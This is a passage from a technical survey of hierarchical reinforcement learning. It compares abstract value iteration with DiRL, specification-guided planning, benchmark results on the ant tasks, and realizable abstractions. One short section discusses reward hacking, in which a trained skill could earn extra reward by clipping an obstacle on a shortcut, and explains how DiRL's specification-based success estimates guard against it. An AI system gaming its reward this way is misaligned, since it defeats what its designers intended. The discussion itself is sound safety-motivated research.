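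Jothimurugan et al. chose R-AVI here because A-AVI would have retrained the options, which takes far more simulator steps. R-AVI needed only enough attempts to estimate the lowest transition probabilities and rewards. A small sample could easily detect the obstacle's effect, since an option that runs into it fails often. The obstacle also left enough other options intact to form a second route. If it had blocked every route, the robot would have needed new skills as well as a new plan. The same approach worked for other start and goal regions in the original maze.

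### Later results on the ant tasks

Researchers still use the ant tasks and compare new methods with HIRO. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Guided Diffusional Subgoals* (2025) introduced HIDI, whose upper level proposes goals with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into samples like its training data. Srivastava and Jerath (2026), in *S3*, gave the upper level an extra reward for choosing goals with predictable outcomes. Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, changed how the upper level learns from old experience, so that it updates the value of the goal it originally set as well as the goal HIRO substitutes for it. All three papers reported higher average success rates than HIRO.

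| Source | Simulator steps | AntMaze | AntPush | AntFall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nachum and colleagues | 10 million | HIRO 99% | HIRO 92% | HIRO 66% |
| *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Guided Diffusional Subgoals* | 5 million | HIRO 72%, HIDI 91% | not reported | HIRO 28%, HIDI 84% (with random noise in the ant's position) |
| Srivastava and Jerath | 5 million | HIRO 79%, new method 83% | HIRO 13%, new method 19% | HIRO 6%, new method 37% |
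| Liu and Jing | 10 million | not comparable | HIRO 0%, new method 14% | HIRO 10%, new method 33% |

HIRO's success rate in AntFall ranges from 6% to 66% in these results. That range is wider than the gap between HIRO and the newer method in any single comparison. Part of the reason is that Nachum and colleagues took the best policy from each run, while the HIDI results are for the policy at the end of training. Some of the averages also come from very few successes. In Srivastava and Jerath's AntFall test, HIRO's mean and standard error are both 0.059, which is possible only if four of the five runs never succeeded.

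None of the three later comparisons includes A-AVI, and none of the methods in them starts with regions drawn by a user. A-AVI's 2021 lead over HIRO can't be used to compare it indirectly with the newer methods, because HIRO's score varies so much between set-ups. A fair ranking would require running A-AVI again alongside the newer methods, with the same simulator settings and measure of success.

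## The link to logical specifications and the reception by other researchers

Later in 2021, in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, Jothimurugan, Bastani and Alur, together with Suguman Bansal, extended abstract value iteration to tasks that a user specifies in logic. Their algorithm, DiRL, still uses regions of the state space, a separately trained skill for each link between regions, and a planner above the skills. It differs in where the graph of regions comes from, what the planner maximizes and the order of training.

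### From a specification to a graph

In abstract value iteration, the user marks the regions and writes a reward, whereas DiRL builds its graph from a SpectRL specification. "Achieve b" becomes a single edge from the start to the region where b holds. "Ensuring b" keeps the shape of the graph, but a trip along an edge only counts if b holds the whole way. For "φ₁; φ₂", DiRL links the final regions of the first graph to the first regions of the second, and for "φ₁ or φ₂" it merges the two starting points. The four researchers proved that a run satisfies the specification exactly when it follows a path through this graph from start to finish.

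In their main example, a robot starts in the bottom-left corner of 9-Rooms. It must visit either the top-left or the bottom-right room, then go to the top-right room, and avoid an obstacle throughout. The graph has four regions and four edges but leaves out the walls, which block the direct way from the bottom-right room to the top-right one. DiRL detects the blockage only when the skill for that edge keeps failing.

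The graph has no cycles, so if a task returns to an earlier room, that room has two vertices. The robot's place in the graph therefore shows how much of the task it has finished. In the older method's planning problem, a doorway is the same state whether the robot is on its way out or back.

However, a specification that contains only the final goal produces a graph whose only edge is the original long task. A DiRL user has to write useful intermediate goals into the specification, just as a user of abstract value iteration has to mark useful regions.

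### Planning for the probability of success

DiRL looks for the path with the highest chance of success, which is the product of the success rates of the skills along it. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest paths, adds up lengths instead, so DiRL gives an edge whose skill succeeds with probability P a length of −log P. Suppose one route consists of two skills that each succeed 90% of the time, and another of skills that succeed 95% and 80% of the time. The first route has length −log 0.9 − log 0.9 ≈ 0.21 and the second −log 0.95 − log 0.8 ≈ 0.27. The first is shorter and more likely to succeed (81% against 76%).

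Abstract value iteration maximizes discounted reward, so it can choose a fast, risky route over a slow, safe one. At γ = 0.95, an option that reaches the goal in 20 steps 60% of the time has a weight of about 0.22, while one that always gets there in 40 steps has a weight of 0.13. Abstract value iteration would choose the first option and DiRL the second. However, DiRL does not distinguish between short and long routes that are equally reliable.

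This difference is hard to remove by changing the reward. In a 2025 tutorial, Jothimurugan, Bansal, Bastani and Alur describe an agent that must eventually reach a goal. One action takes it there immediately half of the time and otherwise traps it permanently. The other leads to a state from which it has a small chance of reaching the goal at each step, so it is certain to arrive eventually. For any discount factor, if that chance is small enough, a reward for being at the goal favours the first action. They also cite a proof that for some tasks without a time limit, no discounted reward makes the right policy optimal in every environment. With a fixed time limit, a reward of 1 at the end of each successful run works, but the agent rarely receives it and learning from it is hard.

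### Training each skill once

DiRL trains a skill only when Dijkstra's search requires its success rate. Suppose the success rates above belong to the two routes in the 9-Rooms task, and each corner room has an open path to the goal. DiRL first trains the two skills that leave the start. The skill to the bottom-right room has the higher success rate (95% against 90%), so DiRL next trains the skill from there to the goal, which gives a complete route with a 76% success rate. The 90% success rate for reaching the top-left room is still higher than 76%, so DiRL trains the skill from there to the goal too and finds the 81% route.

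If the first skill towards the top-left room had succeeded only 70% of the time, DiRL would have stopped at the 76% route and skipped a quarter of the training. Adding a skill never raises a route's chance of success, so no route through the top-left room could have done better.

This order also determines which starting states to train each skill from, so DiRL doesn't need A-AVI's repeated rounds. DiRL works outwards from the start. When it reaches a region, it already has skills for the best known path there, so it runs them, records where the robot arrives and trains the next skills from those states. As a result, the starting states used to train each skill in the final plan match those the skill starts from when the plan is run.

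The simulator only has to restart from states it has already visited, whereas abstract value iteration assumes it can start from any state. If the simulator can't restart from visited states either, the robot can run the earlier skills again to get back to the region, which takes more steps.

Dijkstra's algorithm is guaranteed to find the shortest path only if the edge weights are fixed, and here the weight of an edge depends on how the robot arrived. Suppose one path reaches room C 95% of the time but leaves the robot against a wall, where the next skill works 60% of the time. Another path reaches C only 90% of the time but leaves the robot in the centre, where the next skill works 95% of the time. DiRL keeps the first path because it reaches C more often, and ends up with a 57% success rate instead of 86%. The same failure of the Markov condition affected the older planner. Jothimurugan,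 Bansal, Bastani and Alur call the search order a heuristic.

They proved that the final plan succeeds with a probability of at least the product of its skills' success rates, which equals e to the power of minus the plan's cost. The true probability can be higher because a run may satisfy the specification without following the plan. Unlike the theorems for R-AVI, this result doesn't compare the plan with the best possible one. DiRL also uses one fixed order of skills, although the best choice may differ between states in the same region.

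### DiRL's test against the older method

The main test of DiRL used five specifications of increasing length in 16-Rooms. The shortest asks the robot to reach either of two rooms. The second adds a trip from there to the room diagonally opposite the start, and each of the other three adds another trip to a diagonally opposite room, passing through either of two corner rooms. The robot must also avoid obstacles. The corresponding graphs have 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 edges.

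DiRL learned all five, while none of the other methods tested scaled past the second. Those methods included SpectRL's original learning algorithm, reward machines (automata that change the reward as a task progresses) and the older method, called R-AVI. The number of simulator steps DiRL needed to reach a given success rate grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges, as expected if each skill takes about the same effort to learn.

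The baseline's label, "R-AVI", is probably wrong. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* attributes the baseline's poor scaling to training every skill several times, over several rounds, with different starting states. A-AVI works this way, whereas R-AVI plans once with a given set of options. The explanation makes sense for A-AVI. With 16 edges and five rounds, for example, it would train skills 80 times, compared with at most 16 for DiRL.

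The older method was given the regions and graph that DiRL had built, so it did not have to find them. Its score also counted every run that reached the final region, even if the run violated another part of the specification. Despite these advantages, it fell behind on the long tasks. On a shorter 9-Rooms task, the robot had to choose between two corner rooms, only one of which led directly to the goal, and the older method was the only baseline that learned to reach the goal. This suggests that planning over the skills helped both it and DiRL avoid the dead end.

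The comparison covers only tasks that the older method supports, because that method needs regions that do not overlap and a simulator that can start the robot anywhere in them. It is missing from the results for the shortest 16-Rooms task, two of the five 9-Rooms tasks, and all the tasks for Fetch, a simulated robot arm. The Fetch specification requires the arm to approach a block, hold it, lift it and bring it to a target. These regions overlap, since the arm is usually still holding the block when it lifts it. DiRL learned each of the three Fetch tasks in fewer than 400,000 simulator steps, including the hardest, which also involved a choice between two pairs of targets.

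### Later work by the same group

After 2021, the group built mainly on DiRL and SpectRL, but one paper, *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization* (Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues, 2023), returned to worst-case reasoning. Its two algorithms train skills that should work in any order, so that a robot can carry out a new sequence of subtasks without further training. The paper frames training as a game in which an opponent picks the sequence that is hardest for the current skills. One algorithm trains the skills in parallel, and both outperformed earlier methods in two simulated environments.

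The group had earlier argued against worst-case training because an option only has to work from the states its plan leads to. This argument depends on knowing the plan. If the next task could be any sequence, a skill has to work from any state in which a preceding skill might end.

Abstract value iteration has only a small place in the group's later summaries. Jothimurugan's dissertation has chapters on the theory of learning from specifications, SpectRL, DiRL, tasks with several competing agents, and verification, but none on abstract value iteration. The 2021 paper is not among the five papers it lists as its main basis. The method appears in the dissertation only as a baseline for DiRL and as related work, which fits a thesis about replacing user-written rewards. The 2025 tutorial omits the paper from its bibliography, although "R-AVI" still appears in its plot legends.

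This line of work left open the question of where good subgoals come from. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2025) introduced AutoSpec, which tries to improve a SpectRL specification that is too coarse for a learning algorithm. Such a specification may leave out useful intermediate steps or define the regions behind its conditions too loosely. AutoSpec's four refinement procedures are all sound, meaning that a run that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the old one.

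AutoSpec learns from the runs of an existing algorithm, so it needs some of them to succeed. In its tests, one such algorithm, LSTS, had no successful runs on complex specifications, so AutoSpec couldn't refine those specifications. A user who marks the doorways of a maze by hand doesn't need successful runs to do so.

### Reward hacking and verification

The group argues for specifications partly on safety grounds. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* warns of reward hacking, citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. The tutorial adds that a reward function has to both define the task and guide the learning. To write one for a warehouse robot, an engineer must decide how large the penalty for a collision should be relative to the reward for a delivery, whereas a specification states that the robot must eventually reach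 the target and never touch an obstacle.

DiRL still uses rewards inside each subtask, but it generates them from the specification. For a typical edge, the reward at each step measures how close the robot is to the target region, with a penalty if it violates the safety condition. A skill could in principle get more reward by clipping an obstacle on a shortcut. But DiRL estimates the skill's success rate from the specification, which counts such a run as a failure, so the planner would be less likely to choose that edge. This protects only against errors in training. If the user forgets to mention an obstacle in the specification, neither the reward nor the success rate will account for it.

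The second safety argument concerns verification, which means proving that a controller behaves safely from every permitted starting state. According to Jothimurugan, existing tools can do this for neural network controllers over short periods, but their approximation errors become too large over long ones. He and his collaborators therefore divided the track of a small autonomous racing car into segments, such as straights and turns. For each type of segment, they looked for a set of states in which the car may enter and a set in which it must leave. If the car always drives safely from the first set to the second, and the second set lies within the entry set of whichever segment comes next, the car is safe on a track of any length made of these segments.

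These entry sets play a similar role to subgoal regions, but they come with a proof that covers every state in them, which a sampled version of R-AVI lacks.

Neither argument is a result about abstract value iteration. The 2021 paper still uses an ordinary reward function written by the user, so a badly chosen reward could make its planner choose the wrong plan too. Jothimurugan and colleagues also tested the skills by simulation and did not verify them. Like the later safety work, though, the method divides a long task into short skills that others can examine one at a time.

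### Realizable abstractions

Outside the group, Cipollone and colleagues addressed the paper's central difficulty in December 2025, citing it as an example of the non-Markov effects that often arise in hierarchical reinforcement learning. Their remedy is to track the previous region. In the maze, the small planning problem would then have separate entries for a robot that reaches doorway 4 from region 1 and one that reaches it from region 7. If the robot always faces right when it arrives from region 1, the first entry would no longer be an average over headings.

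In their framework, an abstract model predicts the discounted reward that the robot will collect in a region and its discounted probability of moving on to each neighbouring region. The model is "realizable" if, for each abstract action, some option comes close to these predictions from every state in which the robot can enter from the given previous region. The option may fall short by at most α on the reward and β on each of the probabilities, with both measured after multiplying by 1 − γ. Cipollone and colleagues proved that the real value of a plan is then below its predicted value by at most

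α / (1−γ)² + β|S̄| / ((1−γ)²(1−γ̄))

where |S̄| is the number of abstract states and γ̄ is the abstract model's own discount factor, which can be lower than γ. This alone does not make the plan good, because a model that predicts nothing but failure would also pass. They therefore require the model to be optimistic as well, so that its predictions are at least as high as what any option can achieve. With both conditions, the same expression limits how far the plan is from the best possible one.

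The result resembles the R-AVI bound but improves on it. It compares only states that the robot can enter from the same previous region, and it doesn't require the differences between them to be below a threshold. Long options can also tighten the bound by making γ̄ smaller. In the earlier invented example, with nine regions and an option that takes 50 or 51 steps, the R-AVI bound permitted a loss of about 45. If the robot can enter both of those starting states from one previous region, the new bound permits about 14 when γ̄ = γ = 0.95. If the robot spends at least 50 steps in every region, γ̄ can fall to 0.08 at best, which reduces the permitted loss to about 0.75. That is 60 times tighter than the R-AVI bound, but a plan with a 50-step option can't earn more than about 0.08, so even the new bound would not rule out a plan that always fails.

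Knowing the previous region is also not always enough. In an example from their paper, the robot can enter a region from the same neighbour at two places, one 11 steps from the exit and the other 21 steps away. With γ = 0.95, the discounted weights are 0.57 and 0.34, so no single prediction fits both. The user would have to draw the regions differently.

Cipollone and colleagues built a learning algorithm, RARL, on this theory and proved that it needs only a polynomial number of attempts to find a near-optimal plan. The user must supply more than for abstract value iteration, namely abstract states that cover the whole space and an abstract model with realistic transitions, although RARL can correct rewards that are too high. Like DiRL, RARL learns each skill at most once. New skills can change where the robot enters later regions, and the proof assumes that the older skills still work from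 there. A-AVI retrains its options in every round because this assumption can fail.

The same paper by Cipollone and colleagues lists the 2021 work among methods "validated only experimentally". This is true of A-AVI, which has no guarantee, but the 2021 paper also proves two performance bounds for R-AVI. Cipollone and colleagues also group the work with methods that divide up the state space without defining transitions at the abstract level. But its subgoal regions can leave most of the space uncovered, and R-AVI plans with explicit lower and upper limits on the abstract transitions.
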